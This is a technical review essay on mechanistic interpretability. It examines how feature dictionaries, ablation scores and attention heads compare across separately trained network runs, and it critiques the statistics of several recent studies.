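The rotation $R$ has a closed form, $R=UV^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $Y^\top X$. Unlike CKA, this method gives us a map we can apply to activations. If a researcher has built a monitor for the first run, we can rotate the second run's activations by $R$ and test whether the monitor still works.

Like CKA, Procrustes gives the most weight to directions in which the activations vary strongly. It minimises squared error, so directions in which they barely vary have almost no influence on the fit. If the activations don't vary at all in some directions, any rotation of those directions among themselves fits equally well.

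### Feature dictionaries

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers compare features that they have extracted with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small network trained on the activations of one layer. It approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_k z_k(x)\,d_k,\qquad z_k(x)=\max\bigl(0,\;w_k\cdot(x-b)+\beta_k\bigr).$$

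The encoder weights $w_k$ determine when and how strongly feature $k$ fires, and the decoder direction $d_k$ is the vector the feature adds. Researchers usually match features from two dictionaries by the cosine between their decoder directions.

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the cosine between the vectors two features add puts no constraint on when the features fire. One feature might fire only on French text and another only on German text while both add the same vector, so their cosine is 1 but their firing never overlaps. Two features can also fire on exactly the same inputs and add perpendicular vectors. If the later layers act as a fixed linear map, the similarity between two features' effects on the output is the similarity of their firing multiplied by the cosine between their vectors after the map, so a high value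 of one can't make up for a low value of the other.

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained several dictionaries on the same layer of a vision model, changing only the dictionary's seed, and compared the effect of removing a feature with the effect of removing its match from another seed. A pair passed if the two effects differed by at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

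At the layer where the features act, the squared error of such a replacement, relative to the first feature's contribution, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ the similarity of firing and $r$ the ratio of firing strengths. With equal strengths, $c=0.95$ and $\rho=0.9$, the error is 0.29. A pass requires at most 0.25, so a pair that looks excellent on both measures separately still fails.

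Dictionaries also add seed variation. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries on the same layer of a single Pythia network, with the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same feature in the other dictionary, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were in a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B. When we compare dictionaries from two different networks, we therefore need to know how well two dictionaries from the same network would match, because a score of 42% could mean that the networks agree completely.

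Allowing several features to share a partner makes little difference in these dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose matched features one to one, and found almost the same fraction of shared features when they instead paired each feature with its best match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the sets of features matched by the two methods had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. But these dictionaries contain thousands of features, and the choice of method could matter more for a layer with eight heads.

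### One set of networks, opposite verdicts

In the preprint *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann applied several of these measures to the same networks. The smaller ones are two-layer transformers with about 104,000 weights and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They take a sequence of brackets and output, at each position, the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the sequence is still valid. The larger ones are nine public runs of Pythia-70m, whose residual stream has 512 dimensions.

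McCann trained five of the bracket networks as a group. The first started from scratch, and the other four used its trained input and output matrices, frozen, so these runs should be more alike than ordinary runs of the same recipe. The table gives results for this group and for Pythia. *Explained variance* is 1 if a dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting their average.

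| Comparison between runs | Bracket networks | Pythia-70m | Do the runs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between output probabilities | 0.00002 to 0.00019 | not reported | Yes |
| Squared error of the worst-matching weight matrix, after alignment | 0.26 to 0.30 (target: 0.001) | not reported | No |
| Correlation between ablation effects | 0.52 to 0.69 | not reported | Partly |
| Average best cosine between dictionary directions | 0.89 at late sites | 0.91 to 0.93 at middle layers | Yes |
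| Explained variance when one run's dictionary reconstructs another's activations | below 0 inside the network | −2.11 to 0.75 | No |
| The same, after a Procrustes rotation | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.99 | Yes |
| Average correlation of feature firing, after the rotation | 0.27 to 0.74 | 0.25 to 0.44 | Partly |

We would conclude that the runs share nearly all their features if we looked only at the dictionary directions, but almost none if we applied one run's dictionary to another's activations.

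The ablation result bears most directly on important parts, but it is limited evidence. McCann ablated ten components in each run and correlated the effects in the first run with those in the others. With ten points, a correlation of 0.6 is compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.9. The effects are also very uneven. In the first run, removing the head that counts nesting depth raised the loss by 23, while removing either of two other heads raised it by less than 0.0001. The correlation therefore depends heavily on pairing the depth-counting head correctly. McCann paired components by aligning the networks' weights, but the aligned weights still disagreed, so some pairs may be wrong. The low correlation could mean that importance differs between runs or that the alignment failed.

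The result in the last row weakens the conclusion from the row above it. After the rotation, one run's dictionary reconstructs the other's activations well, but its features often fire on different tokens in the two runs. In Pythia, only 15% to 51% of features, depending on the layer, had a firing correlation above 0.5 between the runs. In the bracket networks, McCann also gave the dictionaries Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The dictionaries reconstructed this noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, nearly as high as for the rotated activations. A dictionary can apparently reconstruct any input well if it has the right mean and covariance, so good reconstruction may not require shared features.

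### Is the difference a random rotation?

McCann's explanation is that the runs compute the same function in coordinate systems that differ by a random rotation, with every rotation equally likely. The previous section's argument about randomly drawn starting weights makes this plausible, at least for plain gradient descent. McCann also cites two properties of the fitted matrices. Their average distance from the identity matrix, $\lVert R-I\rVert_F$, is 31.99 in Pythia, close to the $\sqrt{2\times512}=32.00$ expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Their eigenvalues, which describe the angles through which a matrix turns its input, are also distributed like those of a random rotation.

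The distance is a weak test. For any orthogonal matrix of size $d$,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\operatorname{tr}(R),$$

so every rotation whose diagonal entries add up to roughly zero passes. The eigenvalue test is more demanding, but neither test shows how much of the rotation the data determine.

The high cosines between dictionary directions are a bigger problem for the account. A random rotation sends any given direction to a random place. A Pythia dictionary has about 4,000 directions in 512 dimensions, and the best cosine among that many random candidates is about

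$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 4096}{512}}\approx0.18.$$

If the features were the same up to a random rotation, their unrotated directions should not match, and essentially none would exceed a similarity of 0.5. Without any rotation, McCann reports an average similarity of at least 0.91 and finds that over 99% of features in the middle layers exceed 0.5. That threshold is lenient for the bracket networks, because in their 64 dimensions the best of several hundred random directions reaches about 0.4.

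A dictionary's encoder and decoder both work in the coordinates of the same network, so rotating those coordinates would rotate both. This counts against McCann's suggestion that the decoder directions agree across runs while the encoder reads from a rotated coordinate system. Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities are correlated.

The conflict would disappear if McCann trained all the dictionaries from the same dictionary seed. Their directions would have started out identical, and would still match if training moved them only a little. The match would then come from the dictionaries' shared initialisation rather than from the networks. This is a conjecture, because McCann doesn't report how the dictionaries were initialised in the preprint or in an accompanying post, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

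In other work, though, a shared initialisation seems to have helped dictionaries match. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed, and they warn that another group's success in matching features between layers probably depended on this. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces the stability of one kind of dictionary across seeds largely to a shared initialisation. Given Paulo and Belrose's figure of 42%, a 99% match between dictionaries from *different* networks is also surprising, although Paulo and Belrose used a stricter definition of a match and a type of dictionary that varies more between seeds.

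The data also may not determine the whole rotation. McCann compared two checkpoints of a single bracket network, saved after 30,000 and 58,000 training steps. Without any rotation, the dictionary from one checkpoint reconstructed the other's activations with an explained variance of at least 0.90 at every site, so the strong directions must have moved very little. Yet at the first site, just after the network turns tokens into vectors, the fitted matrix was 10.4 from the identity, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation in 64 dimensions.

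McCann interprets the 10.4 as drift concentrated at the input, but the network's design suggests a simpler explanation, which is that most of this distance could come from directions the activations never use. The task uses only nine tokens, and the network encodes position with six numbers, so the activations at this site occupy at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. The data don't constrain how $R$ rotates the other 49 dimensions among themselves. A matrix that left the 15 alone and rotated the rest at random would be about $\sqrt{2\times49}\approx9.9$ from the identity.

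We can't assume the same is true in the middle of Pythia, where activations have far more room to vary. Unrotated dictionaries fail there, which is good evidence that the strong directions differ between runs. But the tests for randomness give every dimension equal weight, so a matrix could pass them even if the data determine it in only some directions. To find out which directions the data determine, we could fit the rotation on two separate batches of text and check where the two fits agree.

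A practical test would be to apply an intervention built for one run to another run. McCann built steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour, in one Pythia run and added them to others. The outputs changed 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original run. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure used for Pythia gives only the size of the change, so it can't show that the effect reversed. Under the rotation account, the vectors should work properly once rotated to fit the new run, but McCann reports no result for that experiment.

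## What does ablation measure, and does a part's importance carry over to other runs?

An ablation score depends on what we replace the part's output with, how we measure the damage, and which other parts can compensate.

### What replaces the part

Besides zero ablation and mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average, researchers often use resampling ablation, which replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen text.

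These choices can rank components differently. Suppose a network's output is simply the sum of its components' contributions, and we measure damage by the average squared change in the output. For a component whose contribution has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the inputs, the damage is

$$\text{zero: }\mu^2+\sigma^2,\qquad \text{mean: }\sigma^2,\qquad \text{resampling: }2\sigma^2.$$

Suppose head P adds 10 on every input, while head Q adds 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. If damage is measured as the mean squared change in a head's output, zero ablation gives P a score of 100 and Q a score of 1. Mean ablation gives P 0 and Q 1, and resampling gives P 0 and Q 2. Zero ablation therefore makes P look a hundred times as important as Q, even though P's output carries no information about the input.

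Zeroing is still the right choice for measuring the effect of deleting the head. But the later layers were trained with P's constant 10 in the stream. Without it, they receive inputs unlike any in training, so some of the damage may come from those layers malfunctioning rather than from the loss of anything P computed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with a counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its counterpart, setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

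$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}2,\qquad \Delta=a'-a.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to the counterpart's value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. Zeroing the neuron gives the true statement a dose of −4, which is far more than swapping the two statements would. It gives the false statement a dose of +4, which strengthens the evidence that the statement is false. Zeroing therefore produces a strong "false" signal on every input rather than removing the neuron's signal about truth. Setting the neuron to 4, the average of the pair, gives both statements a dose of 0.

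Mean ablation is safer here but not exact. The dataset average may be close to the midpoint of most pairs, but the formula divides by $\Delta$, so a pair with a small contrast can still get a large dose.

The choice of ablation method also matters in tests of whole circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept a core set of connections working in Pythia-1.4b, ablated the rest, and measured how much accuracy on a copying task rose when they restored a further group of connections. Accuracy rose by 0.756 with resampling ablation, 0.141 with mean ablation and 0.004 with zero ablation. In Pythia-70m, restoring such connections raised accuracy by 0.122 with resampling ablation but lowered it by 0.115 with zero ablation. Some of this difference probably arises because little of the network still functions when nearly everything outside the core is ablated. In the three largest models, the core alone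 almost stopped working under mean ablation. Ablating a single head disturbs the network far less, so we shouldn't expect differences this large there.

### How we measure the damage

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct next word, 0.4 to a second word and 0.1 to a third. Ablating head A changes these probabilities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, while ablating head B changes them to 0.4, 0.48 and 0.12.

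| Measure | Ablating A | Ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss | 0 | 0.22 |
| KL divergence from the intact network | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Change in the log-odds of the right word over the rival | +1.39 | −0.41 |
| Is the right word still the most likely? | Yes | No |

Loss depends only on the probability of the right word, so A looks irrelevant. KL divergence depends on any change in the probabilities, so A looks twenty times as important as B. The network does better without A when measured by the log-odds, a typical task score.

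Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. On a fixed set of texts, it gives the same ranking of components as loss but exaggerates large increases. A rise in loss of 0.1 multiplies perplexity by about 1.1, and a rise of 3 multiplies it by about 20. Switching from loss to perplexity can therefore change a correlation between importance and seed stability, as one or two heads whose ablation is very damaging may dominate it.

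*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) shows that two measures of a part's importance can disagree widely in a trained network. Xu trained transformers with 51 million weights on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which the model reads a secret code and is later asked for it. In one run, zeroing four heads in the first layer raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.82 and cut retrieval accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15. Zeroing four other heads in the same layer raised the loss to 1.80 but left retrieval accuracy almost unchanged at 0.85. The two groups were almost equally important for ordinary text, but only the first was needed for retrieval. On a harder version of the task, with more text between the code and the question, zeroing the second group raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.34.

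### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablation can also understate a part's importance, because the rest of the network may make up for the loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, called backup name movers, copied the name instead.

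Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much of the effect of removing the name movers is hidden by the backup heads. The intact network favours the right name over the other by a margin of 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowers the margin only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues also held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, for a total loss of 0.85. The backups' response therefore hides about two thirds of the loss.

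McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that whole layers compensate for one another in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, and called this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of the compensation to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. Suppose the stream has two perpendicular parts of length 3 and 4, so its total length is 5. Rescaling the stream to length 1 gives the second part a length of 0.8. If we remove the first part before rescaling, the second has a length of 1, so later layers receive it 25% more strongly even though nothing has responded to the loss. They attributed another part of the compensation to neurons that oppose an earlier head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. They concluded that this compensation, or self-repair, is noisy and unlikely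 to have a single mechanism.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They argue that the compensating components don't switch on after an ablation, but follow a rule that already holds in the intact network. If $r$ is a later component and $\lambda$ is the dose given to an earlier one, the contribution of $r$ to the right answer is

$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\mathrm{own}_r$ and $\gamma_r$ are fixed numbers. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component contributes more as the earlier signal weakens, which looks like repair. One such neuron in a Gemma model worked against the right answer in the intact network, with a contribution of −2.1. Its contribution rose to +3.9 as the researchers lowered the dose.

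Of the 81 later components the researchers tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the components don't stay inactive until the earlier signal disappears, at least for this task. But the task was a single true-or-false judgement, and the researchers had selected components whose weights visibly promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small's name-copying circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

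This is compatible with what Gong and colleagues report, even though they call backups "dormant". A head with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact network. For example, a head with $\mathrm{own}_r=1.5$ and $\gamma_r=-1$ contributes 0.5 when the name movers work normally and 1.5 when their signal is gone.

On either account, a head's ablation score depends partly on the components after it. An identical name mover could get very different scores in two runs if only one of them has strong backups.

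Backups are hard to find by ablating single parts of the intact network. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a head that does nothing. They instead ablate each head twice, once in the intact network and once with the name movers already removed, and rank heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking put a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. The 94% fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not only on how badly the network is damaged.

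The method works less well elsewhere. Across twelve tests on several mechanisms, the rank correlation between this growth and a head's measured share of the repair averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in eleven. The researcher also has to know which components to remove first.

### The same function with different scores

Suppose four runs each earn 4 units of a task score through two heads. In run A, head 1 supplies all 4 units. In run B, either head can supply all 4 by itself. In run C, the heads supply the 4 units only when both are working. In run D, each head supplies 2 units independently.

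Ablating heads one at a time gives each run different scores, although removing both heads costs 4 units in every run. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, take combinations into account. Let $v(S)$ be the score when only the heads in the set $S$ work. The Shapley value of head $i$ among $n$ heads is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

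This is the average gain from switching on head $i$, over every order in which we could switch on the heads. In run B, whichever head we switch on first adds 4 units and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 2.

| Run | Single ablations (head 1, head 2) | Joint ablation | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: head 1 does everything | 4, 0 | 4 | 4, 0 |
| B: either head is enough | 0, 0 | 4 | 2, 2 |
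| C: both heads are necessary | 4, 4 | 4 | 2, 2 |
| D: each head does half | 2, 2 | 4 | 2, 2 |

The function is equally important in all four runs, but the scores of its parts differ. Even if head 1 had identical weights in runs A and B, single ablation would give it a score of 4 in A and 0 in B. A study that relied on such scores might conclude that an important head in A has no important counterpart in B, even though B contains an identical head.

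Shapley values correct the zeros in run B, but they can't distinguish B from C or D. To distinguish them, we need the effect of the joint ablation minus the sum of the single-ablation effects, which is +4 in B, −4 in C and 0 in D. Exact Shapley values are also impractical for whole models. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are $2^{144}\approx2\times10^{43}$ subsets, and researchers have to sample them. Many of those subsets leave most of the network ablated, which brings back the problem of states that don't occur in training.

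Zeroing the four heads in the first layer of Xu's network one at a time lowered retrieval accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25, a total of 0.37, while zeroing all four together lowered it by 0.69. Xu interprets this as redundancy, but accuracy is a poor measure for deciding, because the network answers correctly whenever the right code has the highest score, however narrow its lead. Suppose four heads each add one unit to the right code's score, and the code needs only two of those units to score highest. Removing any one head would leave the answer correct and removing all four would make it wrong, even though no head duplicates another. Repeating the test while measuring the size of the lead instead of accuracy would show whether the heads back each other up.

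### Does training favour shared work?

Scores would be easier to compare across runs if training pushed every run towards the same arrangement, and symmetry might make it do so. Swapping two heads in a layer acts on the weights as a mirror reflection and leaves the network's function unchanged. If the swap also leaves the weights unchanged, the two heads must be identical. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) proves that training tends to end at solutions that such a reflection leaves unchanged if it includes weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or if the gradients are noisy enough.

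Heads have another mirror symmetry, because reversing the sign of both $W_V$ and $W_O$ leaves a head's output the same. The only matrices unchanged by that reversal are zero, so the symmetric solution is a head that does nothing, which is closer to run A. The earlier symmetry might instead suggest that training spreads work evenly over several heads, as in run D.

Weight decay by itself need not favor either arrangement. Suppose each head contributes the product of two weights, $c_i=u_iv_i$. The penalty on the head is $u_i^2+v_i^2$, which is at least $2|c_i|$. If two heads together have to contribute 4 units, the smallest possible total penalty is 8, whether they split the work 4 and 0, 3 and 1, or 2 and 2. If each head can contribute 4 units alone, as in run B, the smallest possible penalty rises to 16. On these assumptions, weight decay does not explain the backups in GPT-2 small.

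The training data may help explain why circuits are redundant. Bayat Makou and colleagues connect circuit redundancy to Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, whose experiments use artificial sequences with a hidden variable that influences every segment. Each segment is a noisy clue to that variable, so heads that read different segments could each learn to predict part of the same answer. Natural text is similar, since many words in an article reveal its topic. It would take a direct test to show whether this produces interchangeable heads, and whether different seeds produce the same number of them.

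### Do importance scores repeat across seeds?

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky fine-tuned (trained further on a specific task) copies of BERT, Google's pretrained language model, with different seeds. They then removed from each copy the components that seemed least important. The heads and feed-forward layers that survived varied between seeds. Because all the copies started from the same pretrained weights, the researchers could compare heads by number without first having to match them. But this also means the result shows only that fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network can rely on different parts of it. Networks pretrained separately could differ more.

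Xu ran a newer test on six networks trained from scratch, each with 8 layers of 16 heads. All six learned the retrieval task. Xu picked as candidates the heads whose outputs became much more varied as a network learned the task, then checked them by zeroing them. In the run from seed 42, the candidates were four heads in the first layer. In the other five runs, they were in the last three layers.

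Head numbers can't be compared between runs, but layers can, and heads in the last two layers were almost unnecessary in one run but clearly important in another. In the run from seed 42, zeroing all 32 heads in those layers lowered retrieval accuracy only from 0.995 to 0.941. In the run from seed 271, zeroing four heads in those layers lowered it from 0.526 to 0.273, while zeroing four random heads in the same layers lowered it only to 0.518.

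Xu also zeroed the heads in the seed 271 run that had the same layer and head numbers as the four from seed 42. Accuracy fell to 0.251, slightly further than when Xu zeroed that run's own candidates. Xu concludes that both runs use these four heads. But the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so heads with the same number in two runs need not correspond. Xu also compared the result only with random heads in the last two layers, so any four heads in the first layer might have had the same effect. The result does show that the selection method missed important heads in this run, which makes the candidate lists for the other runs less reliable guides to which heads matter.

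Other differences between the two runs make them harder to compare. The network from seed 271 was only about half accurate when Xu ablated it, so the roles of some of its parts may still have been changing. Xu says that all six runs had the same settings, but specifies one optimiser setting only for the run from seed 42, the one with the unusual result. If the other runs used a different value, that setting could have caused the result instead of the seed.

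Importance was more stable within a run than between runs. The four heads from seed 42 remained essential at three points in training. When Xu zeroed them, accuracy fell by 0.59, 0.69 and 0.82. This fits the idea that once parts of a network have developed different functions, those functions are hard to change, even if another seed would have distributed them differently.

In McCann's bracket networks, by contrast, the effects of ablating matched components correlated between runs (0.52 to 0.69), but there were only ten components and the matches were doubtful. Neither study measured the importance of every head in many runs and compared the scores of well-matched heads. A good test would do both and also ablate groups of heads that do the same job, since the four runs in the table above match only on the joint score.

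Each score applies to one run, one intervention and one set of inputs. When Xu zeroed the most important of the four heads from seed 42, retrieval accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.60, so the trained network needs that head's normal output to keep its accuracy on these prompts. This doesn't show that retrieval requires such a head, since another run may use different parts of the network for it. Zeroing the least important of the four lowered accuracy by 0.01, but this doesn't show that the head does nothing, because the other three were still working when Xu removed it.

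## Are the attention heads that vary most across seeds the most important ones?

Bali and colleagues (ICML 2026) conclude that the attention heads that vary most across seeds are the most important ones, at least in the deeper layers of small language models. As of October 2026, their study seems to be the only one that measures both the seed stability and the importance of every head in a network, and no other group appears to have repeated it. The conclusion depends on correlations over 8 to 16 heads at a time, and the stability scores may be too low for important heads that do recur across seeds.

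### 1,210 networks

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 networks from scratch, in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these cover every combination of depth (2, 4 or 8 layers), heads per layer (8 or 16), with or without feed-forward layers, and optimiser (Adam or AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step). The researchers trained 50 networks in each of these configurations, on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two configurations use the GPT-2 small architecture, one with each optimiser. For these, they trained only five networks each, on 9 billion tokens from a different collection.

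In each configuration, one run serves as the anchor. The stability score of each head in that run is its similarity to its best match in the same layer of each other run, averaged over those runs. There are 49 other runs, or four for GPT-2 small. The researchers compute the attention patterns on 100 prompts written by ChatGPT, each 15 to 80 tokens long. The prompts are unfinished openings of stories, dialogues, recipes, contracts and code.

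A head's importance score is how much the perplexity on 100 prompts rises when that head alone is zeroed in the anchor. If these prompts have the same lengths, they contain between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens in total. That is enough to detect a head whose removal severely harms the network, but the scores of heads with small effects will be noisy. The prompts are also much shorter than the 1,024 tokens these networks can process at once, so a head that links distant passages will seem unimportant.

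### Heads in the middle layers have the worst matches

The main example is an 8-layer network with 8 heads per layer and feed-forward layers, trained with Adam. Average stability is 1.0 in layer 1, drops to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rises again towards the output. In the other networks with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer is also between 40% and 80% of the way through.

Some of the missing heads could have moved to another layer, as heads did in Musat and colleagues' induction circuits, but this can't explain most of the dip. When Bali and colleagues searched all layers for matches, scores rose only slightly and the dip remained. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, though matches for heads in the middle of the network were spread more widely over neighbouring layers.

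They also placed heads from all the configurations on a two-dimensional map, according to how each head's output varied between prompts. Heads at the same relative depth clustered together, whatever the total number of layers. This supports the idea that a head's depth is related to its role, but heads in the same cluster can have quite different functions.

Studies of heads with particular roles find more movement. Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models trained from different seeds. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, with striking regularity across seeds, but their layers varied considerably. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), by Pamela Rivière and Sean Trott, studies heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words such as "bank", following nine seeds of a 14-million-weight Pythia model through 154 checkpoints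 each. The heads most responsible for this were in different layers in different seeds, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how networks develop during training. So heads that matter for a task can be in different layers in different runs, but these studies would have to follow unimportant heads too to show that important ones move more.

In Trott's models, the 1,000 steps correspond to about 2 billion tokens, the total amount of text that Bali and colleagues used to train their smaller networks. Those networks took many more steps, each on less text, so the comparison is loose. But some of the heads in these networks may still have been changing when training stopped, and longer training could make the runs either more or less alike.

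The dip also seems to deepen with the size of the network. Bali and colleagues measure the gap in stability between the most and least stable layers, and it is widest in networks with 8 and 12 layers. The gap would widen somewhat even if depth had no effect, because the highest and lowest values in a larger set tend to be further apart. If layer averages were independent draws from one normal distribution, the expected gap would be 1.1 standard deviations for 2 layers, 2.1 for 4, 2.8 for 8 and 3.3 for 12.

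The dip keeps appearing in the same region, so real layers aren't random draws. Still, it would be fairer to compare fixed positions, such as the first layer and the layer halfway through. The 12-layer networks were also trained on different text from the others, so the cleanest evidence on depth comes from the networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers.

The gap was modestly larger with 8 heads per layer than with 16. The size of the candidate pool could explain this too, because doubling the number of candidates raises low best-match scores but can barely raise scores already near 1.

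### Distinctive heads are harder to match

Bali and colleagues also compared each head with the other heads in its own layer of the same run. Heads in the middle layers differed most from one another, while heads in early and late layers were much more alike. Bali and colleagues present this as a second property of the middle layers, but it may also partly explain why stability across seeds is low there.

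Suppose that, in every run, a layer has six nearly idle heads that put almost all their attention on the first token, and two specialised heads that do different jobs. An idle head will find an excellent match in any other run, because there are six to choose from and they all look the same. A specialised head has only one real counterpart, whose pattern may differ in detail. We could detect this by comparing the head's best match in other runs with its best match among its own neighbours:

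| Similarity | Idle head | Specialised head |
|---|---|---|
| Best match in other runs (the stability score) | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Best match among other heads in its own layer | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Difference | 0.00 | 0.45 |

These invented numbers illustrate how the score can mislead. The specialised head has the lower stability, yet it is the one we can identify in another run, because its counterpart there resembles it far more than any of its own neighbours do.

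The difference in the last row serves the same purpose as the rotated baseline that Gurnee and colleagues subtract for neurons. The numbers of candidates it compares are nearly equal, with 8 in another run and 7 in the same layer. It would fail for duplicated heads, since a head with an exact copy in its layer would get a difference of about zero even if both copies recurred in every run. But Bali and colleagues could calculate it from the patterns they already have.

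The score of 1.0 in layer 1 especially needs a baseline because it has two possible explanations. Heads in that layer can use only the tokens and their positions, so changing the seed may affect them less. If so, we could reasonably say that the same heads recur across seeds. But the heads may also match so well because they resemble one another, in which case the score mostly reflects a single pattern common to the layer.

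The fall in stability on longer prompts raises the same problem. Bali and colleagues took 20 prompts of 50 words and shortened them to 40, 30, 20, 10 and 5 words. A token can't attend to later ones, so the attention of the first five words is the same in the short and long versions of a prompt. The fall in stability must come entirely from the words that follow, where unrelated heads agree less often by chance. If heads within one run also became less alike on longer prompts, at about the same rate, the drop in chance agreement could explain most of the fall in stability.

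### Stability and importance within a layer

For each layer of the anchor run, Bali and colleagues correlate each head's stability with the rise in perplexity when that head is zeroed. A negative correlation means that less stable heads tend to be more important. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, with a negative trend across layers.

Bali and colleagues describe this result with varying strength. In the abstract, they write that unstable heads in deeper layers become more important than their peers in the same layer. In the lay summary, they limit this to "some deeper layers". In the results section, they instead compare unstable heads in later layers with unstable heads in earlier ones, and call the later ones much more important. The correlations can't support that comparison, because multiplying every importance score in a layer by ten would leave the layer's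 correlation unchanged.

The paper's conclusion suggests that the components most critical to performance may be the hardest to replicate. To test that, we would have to rank the heads of all layers together. For example, every head in layer 1 could have a stability of 1.0 and raise perplexity by 5 when zeroed. In layer 7, stability could range from 0.8 to 0.9, with the least stable head raising perplexity by 2 and the others by 1. The correlation within layer 7 would be negative, but the most important heads in the network would also be the most stable.

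Even within a layer, the correlations are very uncertain, because they rest on so few heads. The usual 95% interval for a correlation $r$ over $n$ heads is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

The table applies this to an example of a small correlation, −0.3. The last column gives the approximate interval if each run served as the anchor in turn and the average correlation were also −0.3.

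| Heads per layer | Interval with one anchor | Interval with every run as an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.83 to 0.51 | −0.41 to −0.18 (50 runs) |
| 12 (GPT-2 small) | −0.75 to 0.33 | −0.54 to −0.02 (5 runs) |
| 16 | −0.69 to 0.23 | −0.37 to −0.23 (50 runs) |

With one anchor, a correlation of −0.3 is compatible with a strong negative relationship, no relationship or a positive one. The trend across layers is also hard to establish from a single run. In a network with 8 layers of 8 heads, the fitted correlation would have to fall by about 0.95 from the first layer to the last before we could distinguish the trend from chance. With 16 heads per layer, it would have to fall by about 0.6.

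A downward trend in most configurations would be somewhat stronger evidence than a downward trend in any one of them, and Bali and colleagues say that the overall trend is negative. But they report no confidence intervals and no test that combines the configurations.

The formula also assumes well-behaved data, but importance scores are often very uneven. Suppose zeroing one head in a layer does enormous damage, while zeroing any other does almost none. The correlation is then about $z/\sqrt{n-1}$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which that head's stability differs from the layer's average. If the head is one standard deviation less stable than average in a layer of eight, the correlation is −0.38, regardless of how stability varies among the other seven. Using loss instead of perplexity, or a rank correlation, would reduce the problem.

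Layer 1 can contribute little to the trend. If its average stability is close to 1.0, every head in it must be near the maximum, so stability barely varies between heads. A near-zero correlation between importance and stability in that layer therefore wouldn't show that the two are unrelated.

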